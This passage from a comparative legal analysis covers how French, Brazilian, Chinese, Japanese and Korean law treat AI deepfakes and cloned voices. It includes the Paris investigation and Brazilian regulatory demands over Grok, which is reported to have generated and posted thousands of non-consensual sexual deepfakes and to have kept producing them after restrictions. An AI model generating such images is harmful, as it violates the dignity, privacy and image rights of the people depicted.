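Both offences apply only to someone who publishes or passes on the fake, so neither covers making one and keeping it. A victim who learns of such a fake may still have a civil claim under the Article 9 image right.

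Prosecutors have more scope to pursue developers in France than in Germany, because French criminal law can punish companies. If a company's own system posts the fake, prosecutors can argue that the company published it. They can also treat the company as an accomplice, but they must prove that it knowingly helped someone commit the offence. A developer rarely knows about one particular image, but it would have more trouble denying knowledge after weeks of public complaints about thousands of similar ones.

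### The Paris investigation of Grok

Paris prosecutors are pursuing a case of this kind over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies to users on his social network X. They had been investigating X since early 2025 over alleged manipulation of its algorithms, after complaints from members of parliament. Musk denied the accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

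On 2 January 2026 two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, reported that Grok had generated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and posted them on X. Prosecutors added the complaint to their existing investigation, according to *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, from the Hungarian site itmania.hu. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February. By then the investigation also covered Holocaust denial by the chatbot. Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

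The Paris prosecutor then handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). On 7 May the prosecutor's office said it had asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Judges give a suspect this status when they find serious or consistent evidence, and the case can then go to trial or be dropped. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as being placed under formal investigation.

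The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material and the creation of sexual deepfakes. xAI built Grok, so a conviction would show that a developer can be criminally liable for what its model produces. But xAI's position is unusual because Grok posted its pictures directly on a sister company's network. A developer that returns images only to the user who asked for them would have a stronger defence.

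In August, press reports suggested that magistrates might treat X as a co-author of its users' offences rather than as a host, which would remove its safe harbour. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) presents this as unconfirmed. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that a book by Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, due out on 2 September, calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. This suggests the judges had not yet done so by late August.

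The investigation is based on the Penal Code, not Article 9, but the people in the pictures could still receive compensation. French law lets victims join criminal proceedings as civil parties and claim damages from the defendants at trial.

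## How does Brazil link the rights to image and honour with the duties of technology companies?

In January 2026, three Brazilian authorities demanded that X stop its chatbot, Grok, from making sexual images of real people. They cited the right to one's image in Brazil's Civil Code, along with consumer, data protection and platform law. The Supreme Court had already narrowed the safe harbour for online services because it found that the old rule gave people's fundamental rights too little protection.

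### Image, honour and moral damage

Brazil's 1988 Constitution lists the main personality rights itself, whereas German judges had to derive a general right of personality. Article 1 makes human dignity a foundation of the republic. Article 5 declares private life, honour and image inviolable and entitles victims to compensation for material or moral damage. It also provides protection when others reproduce a person's image or voice. Brazilian courts apply these rights directly between private parties, so a claimant can cite the Constitution against a company.

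Articles 11 to 21 of the 2002 Civil Code set out personality rights in more detail. Under Article 11, nobody can transfer or renounce a personality right, although people routinely license particular uses. Article 12 lets a person demand an end to a threat or injury to the right and claim damages. Someone who learns that a company is about to release a clone of their voice can therefore sue before the release. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a claimant need not prove harm or fault to obtain an order against an unlawful act, much as in Switzerland.

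Other articles protect the body, the name and private life, but Article 20 is the most useful against imitations. It allows people to prohibit the use of their words or image if the use damages their honour or reputation, or if it serves a commercial purpose. Read literally, it would let the subject of an unflattering biography block the book, so the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that biographers do not need permission, though the subject can still claim compensation afterwards. The maker of a satirical deepfake could also argue that no permission is needed, but the 2015 case concerned books, not fabricated footage.

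Under Precedent 403, which the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court on the interpretation of federal statutes, issued in 2009 to sum up its case law, people can claim compensation without proving harm when someone publishes their image for economic or commercial purposes without authorisation. One of the cases behind the precedent concerned the actress Maitê Proença, after a newspaper printed a nude photograph that she had posed for in *Playboy*. The Superior Court of Justice awarded her moral damages, which a Rio de Janeiro court had refused on the reasoning that only an ugly woman would feel humiliated.

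Precedent 403 removes only the need to prove harm. The claimant must still be recognisable, and the defendant must have published the image for gain. A shop's advertisement using an AI-made likeness of an actress clearly meets these conditions. The developer of the image model would reply that its customer published the image.

The precedent mentions only images, but in 2017 the same court held that personality rights also protect the voice, either as a right of its own or as part of a person's image or identity. The claimant, who had recorded messages for a telephone system, lost because the company used the recordings as she had agreed. A voice actor would have a stronger claim against a company that used their recordings to build a voice clone, unless the contract allowed cloning.

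A claimant in Brazil may also recover some of the defendant's profits, which German courts do not order. In 2018 the Superior Court of Justice ruled for an actress whose name and image a pharmacy had used to advertise a slimming product. It held that she could claim, in addition to damages, the part of the profit that came from using her identity, and left the calculation to an expert. For a cloned voice that sells well, this share of the profits could exceed a licence fee.

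Brazilian courts do not yet seem to have settled on a usual sum for AI imitations. Judges normally set moral damages by looking at what courts have awarded in similar cases, then adjusting the figure for the gravity of the harm and the defendant's conduct and means. Because there are so few AI cases to compare, they have to start from awards in older disputes over photographs and advertising.

### From court orders to notices

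Victims who cannot find the person behind a fake usually turn to the platform that carries it. Until recently, this rarely led to compensation, because Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, made online services liable for their users' posts only if they disobeyed a specific court order to remove them. Most safe harbours protect platforms less, according to WILMAP's case summary *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*. Under the EU's rules, for instance, a hosting service can lose its protection once it knows about illegal material.

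Legislators wanted to prevent private censorship, because a service that risks liability for every complaint will tend to delete lawful posts. According to *Judgment on the Constitutionality of Article 19*, a technical note by the free expression group Artigo 19, they also had in mind a recent overreaction, a 2007 case in which a court had YouTube blocked across Brazil because of one intimate video of a television presenter. Article 21 of the law made an exception for nude and sexual images, for which a notice from the victim was enough.

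Two women challenged the general rule. The first had found a fake Facebook profile in her name that insulted other people, and Facebook left it up after she reported it. The second, a teacher, had been disparaged by members of a community on the social network Orkut. Both companies removed the material once a court told them to, and argued that they therefore owed no compensation. In 2017 the Supreme Court took up the cases as Themes 987 and 533. Themes are disputes whose outcome guides all Brazilian courts.

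On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional. It clarified the ruling on 17 June 2026, when the decision also became final. The Tribunal Regional Federal da 6ª Região's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a court bulletin, reprints the rules that apply until Congress passes a new law:

| Material | When the service is liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts, and accounts reported as fake | If it leaves the material up after a notice, unless it has checked carefully and shows reasonable doubt that the material is unlawful |
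| Offences against honour | If it disobeys a specific court order |
| Exact copies of a post that a court has already found offensive | If it leaves them up after a notice; no new order is necessary |
| Paid advertising and artificially spread material | Even without a notice, unless it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Mass circulation of certain serious crimes | If it fails systematically to prevent or remove them |
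| Private messages, email and closed calls | If it disobeys a specific court order |

After a notice, the service and the material's author become jointly liable, so a victim can recover the whole sum from the service alone. This helps when the author is anonymous or has no money. The court added joint liability and the defence of reasonable doubt in its 2026 clarification, according to a note by the law firm Trench Rossi, *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026). Services therefore have a reason to keep records of how they decided to leave something up.

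The list of serious crimes includes child sexual abuse material, terrorism, human trafficking and several crimes against women, among them psychological violence. For these crimes, the court imposed a duty of care that requires a service to take the measures that offer the highest level of safety for its kind of activity, given the state of the technology. One illegal post does not prove a systemic failure, and the ordinary notice rule applies to it instead.

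The court stated that none of these rules creates strict liability. In 2025 it referred to a "presumption of liability" for advertisements, but in 2026 it changed this to a presumption of fault that the service can rebut. The rules apply from 5 August 2025, including to older material that stayed online after that date. Services had a further 60 days from June 2026 to implement the duty of care.

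### Where a fake fits

The rule for a deepfake depends on which right the victim invokes. Suppose a fake video shows a doctor recommending a useless pill. Using a face to sell a product without consent violates the image right, so the doctor can send the platform a notice. If somebody paid to promote the video, the platform is presumed to be at fault even before the doctor complains. A fake video of the same doctor confessing to malpractice attacks honour, and the platform can wait for a court order before acting.

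Many fakes violate both image and honour rights. The victim of a fake confession will describe it as misuse of their image, while the platform will describe it as defamation. The court did not specify in its text which description prevails. If a court let the platform choose, people copied by AI would have less protection than victims of fake accounts, who need only send a notice.

The honour exception is meant to protect critical reporting and has little to do with deepfakes. Massaro and Reis (2025) explain in *From Shield to Scrutiny* that most of the lawsuits that researchers classify as judicial harassment of Brazilian journalists are honour claims. If a notice were enough, a politician could have critical reporting removed by calling it defamatory. That argument is weaker for a fabricated recording, which is not reporting, but a platform reviewing a complaint may not know that the recording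 is fabricated.

Massaro and Reis regard the ruling as a compromise, since one judge had proposed striking out Article 19 and making services strictly liable for many kinds of material. They also expect services to remove too much, because "unlawful acts" covers a vast range of disputes. They point out that some judges might see a systemic failure in ten posts and others only in hundreds, and that it is unclear whether a single victim can claim compensation for such a failure. Trench Rossi notes that the 2026 clarification did not set deadlines for removal or say in detail what a valid notice must contain.

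### What Brazilian authorities demanded over Grok

The duty of care soon became part of the case against X. In January 2026 the federal deputy Erika Hilton complained to ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, that Grok would edit pictures of other people, including those other users had posted, without effective checks on consent or age.

On 20 January three authorities sent X a joint recommendation, according to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*. They were ANPD, the federal prosecution service (MPF) and Senacon, the national secretariat for consumer protection. X had already announced some restrictions, but ANPD's inspectors had tested them and found them insufficient.

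In the recommendation, MPF, Senacon and ANPD asked X to do five things:

- stop Grok immediately, in all versions and subscription plans, from generating sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent;
- set up, within 30 days, a procedure for finding and deleting the material that was already on X;
- enforce its own rules against non-consensual nudity and child exploitation, suspend offending accounts and report monthly;
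- give people an effective way to complain about synthetic content that depicts them;
- write a data protection impact assessment on Grok's manipulation of people's images and voices.

X had until 27 January to confirm that it had taken the first step. The recommendation was not binding, but the authorities warned that they could go to court or impose sanctions if X ignored it.

Personality rights were a small part of the legal case. The authorities mentioned Article 20 of the Civil Code once, together with provisions of the Consumer Defence Code on safe products and services. Most of their arguments relied on other laws, including the child protection statute, the data protection law and the Penal Code's offence of psychological violence against women. They also argued that X might be advertising deceptively, because its terms of use forbade the images that its tool produced.

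Article 20 of the Civil Code requires a victim to come forward, but consumer and data protection authorities can act for thousands of people at once, including those who do not know that a fake of them exists. Data protection law also applies to the editing of a photograph before anyone publishes the result.

X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. In February the authorities tested Grok again and found that it still produced sexual deepfakes, according to TRT World. ANPD and Senacon then ordered X to prevent such content immediately and to document within five business days that its measures worked. The MPF required monthly reports with figures on removals and suspensions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office and National Consumer Secretariat*, and criticised the company's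 lack of transparency. These were administrative measures, so they did not compensate the people in the pictures.

### Is a model's output "third-party content"?

X's most obvious defence was Article 19. Even in its reduced form, the article concerns damage from content "generated by third parties", and users had typed the requests and often supplied the photographs. The authorities answered that X was a co-author of the images, not only an intermediary, because they came from an interaction between users and a tool that X had created and offered to the public. They added that, even if a court disagreed, X would have breached the Supreme Court's duty of care.

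The authorities' reading better fits the purpose of the safe harbour. Artigo 19's note describes the question as one of liability for content that companies "did not produce, but hosted and distributed". A social network cannot read every post before it appears, and a rule that made it liable for all of them would silence users. An AI company's position is somewhat different, because it decides which requests its model will fulfil and can test the model before release.

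The company's share in authorship varies between outputs, however. A user who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a nude has chosen the victim and the content, and the model generates the image as requested. If a user instead asks a chatbot who the colleague is and receives an invented criminal record, the user has contributed nothing unlawful. The argument that the company is a co-author is strongest in the second case, though the Brazilian authorities developed it for the first.

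The classification matters most for false statements. If a court treated a chatbot's answer as third-party content, the honour exception would apply, and the company would owe no compensation until it disobeyed a court order. The company might also compare a chat to private messaging, which keeps the old protection. But the Supreme Court reserved that protection for communications between people and for other services that do not interfere with the flow of information, whereas a chatbot writes one side of the conversation.

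If Article 19 does not apply, the company may face a stricter rule than a platform would. The Supreme Court ruled out strict liability only under its own rules on third-party content. Articles 12 and 14 of the Consumer Defence Code make suppliers liable for defective products and services without proof of fault, and the authorities cited both articles against X. Article 17 of the code protects everyone a defective service injures, so it can cover a woman whose photograph Grok altered even if she never used the chatbot.

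A supplier can avoid this liability by proving that its service had no defect or that somebody else was solely to blame. X could blame the user who asked for the image. The co-author argument would also help the victim here, because a user cannot be solely to blame for an image that X helped to make. X would then have to show that its service was as safe as the public could reasonably expect, which is difficult if simple requests for fake nudes succeed.

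The authorities addressed X's Brazilian subsidiary and treated Grok as X's own tool, so they did not have to decide whether a developer that only licenses a model to other businesses is also liable. The Supreme Court's final text does not mention generative AI. The 2025 version used the word "chatbots", but only as an example of how illegal posts spread artificially, and the court removed it in 2026.

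### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (2026), a decree on the protection of women online, has since set direct rules on AI and intimate content. Article 9 bars internet services from using AI to generate or alter intimate content of another person. Article 10 requires AI services to install safeguards that recognise and block requests for such content, in proportion to their traffic and level of risk.

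Other articles of the decree expressly cover services that carry third-party content, but these two apply regardless of who wrote the prompt or whether anybody publishes the result, so they avoid the dispute over Article 19. The definition of intimate content includes audio and text as well as pictures, so it covers a cloned voice in a sexual recording, which the German bill may miss. Article 9 does not mention consent, but it calls the person depicted the "victim", which suggests that it targets non-consensual images.

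Platforms must also remove intimate content within two hours of a notice from the victim or her representative, and then block attempts to upload it again. Since 2018, it has been a criminal offence in Brazil to make a montage that places somebody in a nude or sexual scene, even if nobody else sees it. France still lacks such an offence, and Germany is trying to introduce one.

The decree took effect on 20 July 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Regulation of digital platforms expands providers' obligations* (2026), and ANPD enforces it. A company could challenge Article 9 in court, because a Brazilian president may issue decrees to implement statutes but not to create wholly new obligations, and the 2014 internet law does not mention generated images. The Supreme Court gave the government some support in June 2026 by stating that the executive may regulate the duties arising from its ruling.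 But those duties concern third-party content, so they are a less certain basis for rules on what a company's own model produces.

In August 2026 ANPD (2026) planned a review of AI apps that can produce intimate images. It intended to ask Google's and Apple's app stores for download figures, then question the makers of the apps that together accounted for at least 95 per cent of those downloads in Brazil. The agency included the stores because some apps only make such images. It scheduled the work to finish by November. Companies that appear to be breaking the rules may face sanctions.

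By late November, ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police were also checking platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

### The AI bill

Congress has been working on a general AI law, bill PL 2338/2023, since before the Grok complaints. The Senate approved it in December 2024, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança*, and in May 2025 the Chamber of Deputies sent it to a special committee, where the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, drafts the committee's text. The committee ended the year without a vote, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025).

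In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote again, saying that deputies were still drafting the text and wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*).

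The Senate's version of the bill requires AI systems that use a person's image or voice to respect the personality rights in the Civil Code. This adds no new right, but it would make it harder for a developer to argue that these rights concern only the people who publish fakes. The bill's rules on evidence would help claimants more. Under Article 37, as quoted in a Senate document, a judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the workings of the AI system make proof excessively difficult. A company accused of training its model on a voice actor's recordings would then have to show that it had not used them.

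The Chamber may still change all this. It also has proposals from the Grupo de Trabalho sobre deepfakes, a federal working group created in May 2025. The group's report covers fake nudes and a specific article on deepfakes.

### The Civil Code reform and the dead

The other bill, PL 4/2025, would rewrite much of the Civil Code. A committee of jurists proposed changing or repealing 897 of the Code's 2,063 articles and adding about 300, according to *Atualização do Código Civil Brasileiro* (2026), from the lawyers' institute IAB Nacional.

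One new article, 2.027-AN, deals with AI-made images of living and dead people. Such images became controversial in 2023, when the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982, appeared to sing with her daughter Maria Rita in a commercial for Volkswagen's 70th anniversary in Brazil. The family had agreed, and the advertising industry's self-regulatory council dismissed the complaints. A separate bill on AI images and audio of dead people, PL 3592/2023, followed in the Senate.

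Under the current code, close relatives can already object to the use of a dead person's image. But Article 20 applies to existing pictures of the person, and its test is whether their use harms the person's reputation or is commercial. It has no rule on whether heirs may approve a performance the person never gave, or on what should happen if the person would have hated it.

According to a presentation on the Senado Federal's website, Article 2.027-AN would permit such images for lawful activities on several conditions. The person must have given express, informed consent in advance, or their heirs must give it. The image must respect the person's dignity, reputation and "way of being or thinking", and commercial use of a dead person's image needs specific authorisation. Anyone who publishes the image must label it as AI-generated.

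The presentation criticises the article for applying the same rules to the living and the dead, even though heirs decide for someone who can no longer refuse, change their mind or sue. Heirs may also profit from consenting, and the condition about the person's way of thinking would limit them only if another relative were willing to go to court. For the living, the consent rule looks too broad because, read literally, it would also cover satire that Article 20 might allow today. The rule's opening words mention only images, so judges would have to extend it to cloned voices.

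The reform is far from becoming law. By the end of June 2026, the Senate committee had received amendments numbered up to 893, and its mandate ran until 22 December, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4, de 2025* (2025). After the Senate votes, the bill must still go through the Chamber of Deputies.

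## What have courts in China, Japan and South Korea decided about AI-cloned voices?

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court, which hears online disputes, ordered the developer of a cloned voice to compensate the person whose voice it had copied. The Berlin judges did not decide whether the developer was liable, because Manfred Lehmann had sued only a customer. A Seoul court stopped the sale of a cloned singing voice in July 2025, and a Tokyo court ruled on a cloned narrator in September 2026. China, Japan and South Korea all have civil codes, but their courts relied on three different bodies of law.

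### China's article on voices

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a book on personality rights. It lists name, likeness, reputation and privacy, and adds other interests that follow from personal freedom and dignity. This last provision serves the same function as the German general right of personality, but China's legislature wrote it into the code.

Article 1019 of China's Civil Code forbids making, using or publishing another person's likeness without consent. Because the ban covers making a likeness, a Chinese victim has a statutory claim at an earlier stage than a German victim. Article 1023 applies the protection of likeness to the voice "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, includes both articles in its English summary of the Beijing case.

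One such change concerns recognition. Most people can recognise a face from one photograph, but the Beijing judges said listeners learn to identify a voice by hearing it repeatedly or over a long time.

### Who had to pay for Yin's voice

The claimant, a voice actor surnamed Yin, found videos on several popular apps that used her voice without her knowledge. She traced them to a synthetic voice sold under the name "Moxiaoxuan", according to Shine's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*. Five companies had handled her recordings or the finished voice, and she sued them all. Their roles appear in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight AI cases:

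| Company | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | Commissioned Yin's recordings, owned the copyright in them and gave them to the software company | Damages, jointly with the software company |
| Software company (the developer) | Built the voice from one of Yin's recordings and sold it | Damages and a written apology |
| Cloud platform | Carried the developer's sales | No damages |
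| Intermediary | Bought the voice from the developer for the app operator | No damages |
| App operator | Offered the voice to its users | A written apology, but no damages |

The media company and the developer argued that they had permission because the media company owned the copyright. The judges held that copyright in a recording does not include a right to let others process the speaker's voice with AI, so the media company had sold the developer a right it did not have. The law firm Marks & Clerk concludes that commercial AI use needs the speaker's specific and explicit authorisation.

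The judges listened to the voice in court and asked whether the general public, or the public in the relevant field, could connect it with Yin from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. They found a close match, and the developer had used only her recordings. Yin did not have to be famous or show that anyone had been fooled. That makes the test easier to meet than the one in Berlin, where the judges asked whether listeners would think Lehmann himself had spoken.

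The app operator, the intermediary and the cloud platform owed no damages because they were not at fault. WIPO explains that the app operator had paid a reasonable price and had good reason to believe the developer had permission. The operator still had to apologise because it had used Yin's voice without her consent. If a defendant refuses to apologise, Article 1000 lets the court publish the judgment at the defendant's expense. The judges did not need to order anyone to stop, since the developer and the app operator had already withdrawn the product.

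Yin asked for 600,000 yuan and received 250,000 (about $34,500) for economic loss. The judges considered how the companies had behaved, what similar products cost and how often people had played the voice. The award is roughly eight times Lehmann's, which covered two videos rather than a product on general sale.

Nobody appealed the ruling, and in May 2025 the Supreme People's Court included it in a set of "typical cases" on the Civil Code. National Law Review compares this to an American court marking a decision as precedent, but China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* notes that typical cases guide judges without binding them. The second reading is probably better, because China has a separate category of "guiding cases" that courts are supposed to follow. In a later case discussed by Marks & Clerk, a Chinese court ruled that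 an AI voice did not infringe personality rights.

### Sales videos, swapped faces and AI companions

The other Beijing cases concern who else can be liable besides the person who makes the imitation. In one, an influencer promoted parenting books sold by a company's online shop, using footage of Li, a well-known speaker on education, and an AI imitation of Li's voice. The company had not made the video, but the court held it jointly liable with the influencer because it had commissioned the promotion, earned money from it and had the power to review it. Since Li's face and voice appeared throughout the video, the company should have checked whether Li had agreed.

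The app operator in Yin's case had also relied on somebody else's work, yet it paid nothing. The difference seems to be that a bookseller can see that a famous lecturer is advertising its books, while the buyer of a synthetic voice with an invented name may not know that it imitates a real person.

A second case shows a limit of the likeness right. Liao posted videos in traditional Chinese costume, and a company's app turned them into templates into which paying users could insert faces. The company had replaced Liao's face with other people's. The judges found no violation of the likeness right, because viewers would not recognise Liao from the make-up, clothes, lighting and camera cuts that remained. But the company had infringed Liao's rights over personal information by feeding footage of Liao's face into the software without consent. It had to apologise in writing and pay for mental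 harm, even though another firm supplied the face-swapping technology.

In a third case, Sun, a member of a photography chat group, used AI to turn another member's profile photograph into revealing anime-style images and posted one to the group. The other members could tell from the face, the pose and the conversation that it showed Cheng, whose photograph Sun had used, so the cartoon style was no defence. The court found that Sun had violated Cheng's rights to likeness and reputation. Sun had also sent Cheng distorted images privately, including one showing a figure with three arms. These could not damage Cheng's reputation because nobody else saw them, but the court held that they violated Cheng's dignity and therefore the general personality right. It ordered Sun to apologise publicly and compensate Cheng.

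The most important case in the collection for developers predates Yin's and involved a bookkeeping app that let users create an "AI companion" with a name, a picture and a relationship, such as boyfriend or sister. Many users chose the same celebrity. The company's algorithm recommended this character to other users, and its software used pictures and phrases that users had uploaded to send flirtatious lines in the celebrity's name. The court found that the company had violated the celebrity's rights to name and likeness and the general personality right.

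The company could not pass responsibility to its users, because its rules and algorithms had encouraged and organised the uploads that made the app's main feature work. The court therefore treated it as a content provider, not a neutral technical service. Brazilian authorities made a similar argument when they called X a co-author of Grok's images. The Chinese reasoning may not extend to every chatbot, because a company whose general-purpose model plays a celebrity at one user's request has done much less to organise the imitation.

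Separately from any lawsuit, Chinese regulations require providers of tools that edit faces or voices to remind users to get the consent of the person concerned, as DLA Piper explains.

### Publicity rights in Japan

Japan has no statute on a person's image or voice. Its courts developed personality rights from the constitution and the Civil Code's general rule on unlawful harm, and later derived a right of publicity from those rights.

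Japan's Supreme Court explained the connection between the right of publicity and personality rights in 2012. The pop duo Pink Lady had sued a magazine that printed 14 photographs of them with an article on losing weight by dancing to their songs. The court said that a name or likeness symbolises the individual's personality, and that everyone has a right not to have theirs used without good reason. If the name or likeness also attracts customers, the person has the exclusive right to exploit that attraction. The Japanese right of publicity therefore has the same name and purpose as the American one, but the same legal basis as the protection of dignity and honour. This is consistent with a 2004 ruling in which the court refused to let the owners of famous racehorses control the use of the horses' names in a video game.

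The right is also narrow, because someone violates it only if they use the identity solely to exploit its appeal to customers. Examples in the 2012 judgment include selling a person's picture as a product in itself and using it in an advertisement. Pink Lady lost because the photographs illustrated the article.

### Kenjiro Tsuda's case against TikTok

The 2012 judgment concerned names and likenesses, so it left open whether a voice could qualify. That question arose in the case of Kenjiro Tsuda, the voice actor who plays Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account named "Nanami" had posted at least 188 videos about urban legends and similar subjects, all narrated in a voice that sounded like his. The account earned 500,000 to 750,000 yen a month (roughly $3,000 to $4,700), according to Park (2026), in *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다*.

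Tsuda did not know who ran the account. In November 2025 he sued TikTok's operator to have the videos deleted, relying on publicity rights and Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* (Jiji Press) described the case as probably the first of its kind in Japan. TikTok's side answered that the narrator had a generic male voice and that the uploader claimed to have trained the AI on a friend's voice. *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda’s lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (V, 2026) reported that the account had disappeared by May 2026. The company said it no longer had the data and asked the court to dismiss the case.

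The Tokyo District Court did so on 30 September 2026, since there was nothing left to delete. But the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, first compared the voice to a portrait as a symbol of the individual's personality, according to KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, an Associated Press report. She added that unauthorised use with an obvious intention to exploit the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice would infringe publicity rights.

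Tsuda lost, so the court's view that publicity rights protect a voice was not necessary to the result, and other Japanese courts can depart from it. Press reports differ on how broad that protection is. The Associated Press refers to Tsuda's own voice, while KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却 一方で「声もパブリシティ権の保護対象」と認める* (2026) gives a general rule that a voice can qualify for protection if it attracts customers. The safest reading is that the court recognised the right but awarded Tsuda nothing.

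The emphasis on intention suggests how a court could handle the case of the friend. People may sound alike by chance, and a court that considered only the sound might punish the friend for having a similar voice. An uploader who names an account after Tsuda's best-known character, however, reveals why they are using the voice. Under the Tokyo approach, evidence about the account and its business may matter as much as the recording.

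Tsuda also lost the chance of a fuller judgment because of the remedy he chose. Yin's demand that the companies stop had likewise become pointless, but she had also claimed damages, so the Beijing judges still had to decide who was liable. Tsuda did get the account removed from TikTok some months after he sued. To recover any of its earnings, he would probably have to identify the uploader.

Suing the company that built the voice may now be easier. Park reports that an advisory body to Japan's Justice Ministry issued guidance in August 2026 that publicity rights cover actors' voices, and that companies developing or supplying generative AI may share liability, depending on the infringement. The guidance does not bind judges, and no developer was a party to the Tokyo case. There are many potential claimants. A Japanese non-profit counted more than 40,000 social media posts that used voices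 without permission, with 335 million views in total.

### The singer who agreed to train an AI

Yin had never agreed to any AI use of her voice. In a South Korean case, by contrast, a singer had knowingly supplied recordings to train an AI, and the dispute was about what the company could do with the result.

The singer had worked on theme songs for animation and advertising for more than ten years and had already recorded material for one music program. The company behind that program then asked the singer to record 50 pop songs for an upgrade. The contract described the work as producing singing data for developing AI voice-synthesis software, and the singer received 10 million won (about $7,000). The company used the recordings to make a voice for a different music program and put it on sale. Buyers could use it to produce songs that sounded like the singer.

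On 21 July 2025 the Seoul Central District Court ordered the company to stop making and selling the voice (case 2025카합20687, summarized in Korean Lower Court Reports' *각급법원(제1,2심) 판결공보*, 2026). The court applied the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. Since June 2022 this statute has prohibited businesses from using the name, likeness, voice or signature of a person widely known in Korea without permission, in a way that violates fair commercial practice and harms the person's economic interests.

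Most people would not recognise the singer's name, but the judges considered it enough that producers of animation and advertising music knew the voice, because they were the customers for it and because names and faces matter less in that trade. The statute is therefore useful to working performers who are not celebrities, much like the reference to the "relevant field" in Yin's case.

The company's best argument was the contract. The judges rejected it for several reasons:

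- The contract did not mention what the finished voice would sound like, or whether buyers could use it to make songs that resembled the singer's own.
- A developer can keep a new voice distinct, for example by blending in other people's recordings. Someone who supplies training data therefore does not necessarily expect a copy.
- Recordings also contain singing technique and breathing, so a developer may want them for reasons other than the sound of the voice.
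- The fee was too low to be the price of a substitute that could take future work from the singer.

The singer had therefore consented to training but not to the sale of a near-identical voice. The judges also found no evidence that the company had explained specifically how it would use the recordings, and they considered this contrary to fair practice.

The published summary does not name the parties, but the date, fee and product match an order that Yoon Min-soo, head of the Korean company ST Media, described to customers of its virtual singer UNI. Yoon remembers telling the performer in 2024 that the new software would reproduce their voice exactly, and says that later messages repeated this. The performer objected the day before the release, fearing a loss of work. Yoon thought that a contract to develop voice-synthesis software obviously allowed the company to sell the software. He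 also thought it was unfair to blame only the company for vague wording, since it had used almost the same standard contract eight years earlier.

The Seoul order is an interim injunction, so the singer had only to make a plausible case, and a full trial might have given those messages more weight. The company did not overturn the order, and it became final. According to Yoon, the court made the singer provide security of 100 million won, ten times the fee, in case the company later won. It refused to add a penalty of one million won for each day the company disobeyed or to have a bailiff collect the product. ST Media stopped selling the voice on 23 July and began looking for a new performer.

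### When the voice has no market value

The Tokyo and Seoul decisions weaken the contrast between civil-law personality rights and the American right of publicity, because a claimant who relies on the commercial branch of a personality right must show that the voice has commercial value. If someone cloned a retired teacher's voice to ask her family for money, her claim would probably fail under the Korean statute and under Japanese publicity rights. She would have a stronger claim in China, where the Beijing court treats a voice as part of the person and requires only that listeners recognise it. Even there, the damages may be small if the court calculates them from market prices.

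Korean law does give her another route. In October 2025 the Supreme Court held that recording or broadcasting someone's voice without consent can violate a personality right over the voice (Shin & Kim, *대법원 2025. 10. 16. 선고 2025다204730 판결*). Judges must weigh how the defendant obtained the recording, whether they spread it, their purpose and how much harm they did. The claimant, an employee whose manager had secretly recorded their conversations, lost because the employer had used the recordings only as evidence in the dispute. A fraudster with a cloned voice would have no comparable justification. In *목소리에도 주인이 있다*, a lawyer's column, Jeong (2026) also notes that private individuals can claim damages when their personality rights are violated. In Japan, Takahashi's comparison of the voice to a portrait would support a similar claim, but she did not have to decide one.

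### What a valid consent would have to include

In both Beijing and Seoul, the defendants used recordings that a performer had willingly made for payment. They lost because they treated permission for one use as permission for another. Jeong advises companies to specify in the contract what they will make, how closely it may resemble the person, where and for how long they will use it, and how they will earn money from it.

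A company that follows this advice can still obtain broad rights for little money, especially from performers who need the work. The Seoul order gives those performers little protection, because its reasoning depends on what the contract left out. Chinese law offers more. Under Article 1021 of the Civil Code, courts must resolve doubts about a likeness licence in favour of the person whose likeness is used. Article 1022 lets that person end a fixed-term licence early for a legitimate reason, although they may have to compensate the other side. Since the code extends the rules on likeness to voices, a Chinese voice actor could argue that both articles apply to an AI licence. The code does not specify what a developer must then do with a model already trained on the voice.

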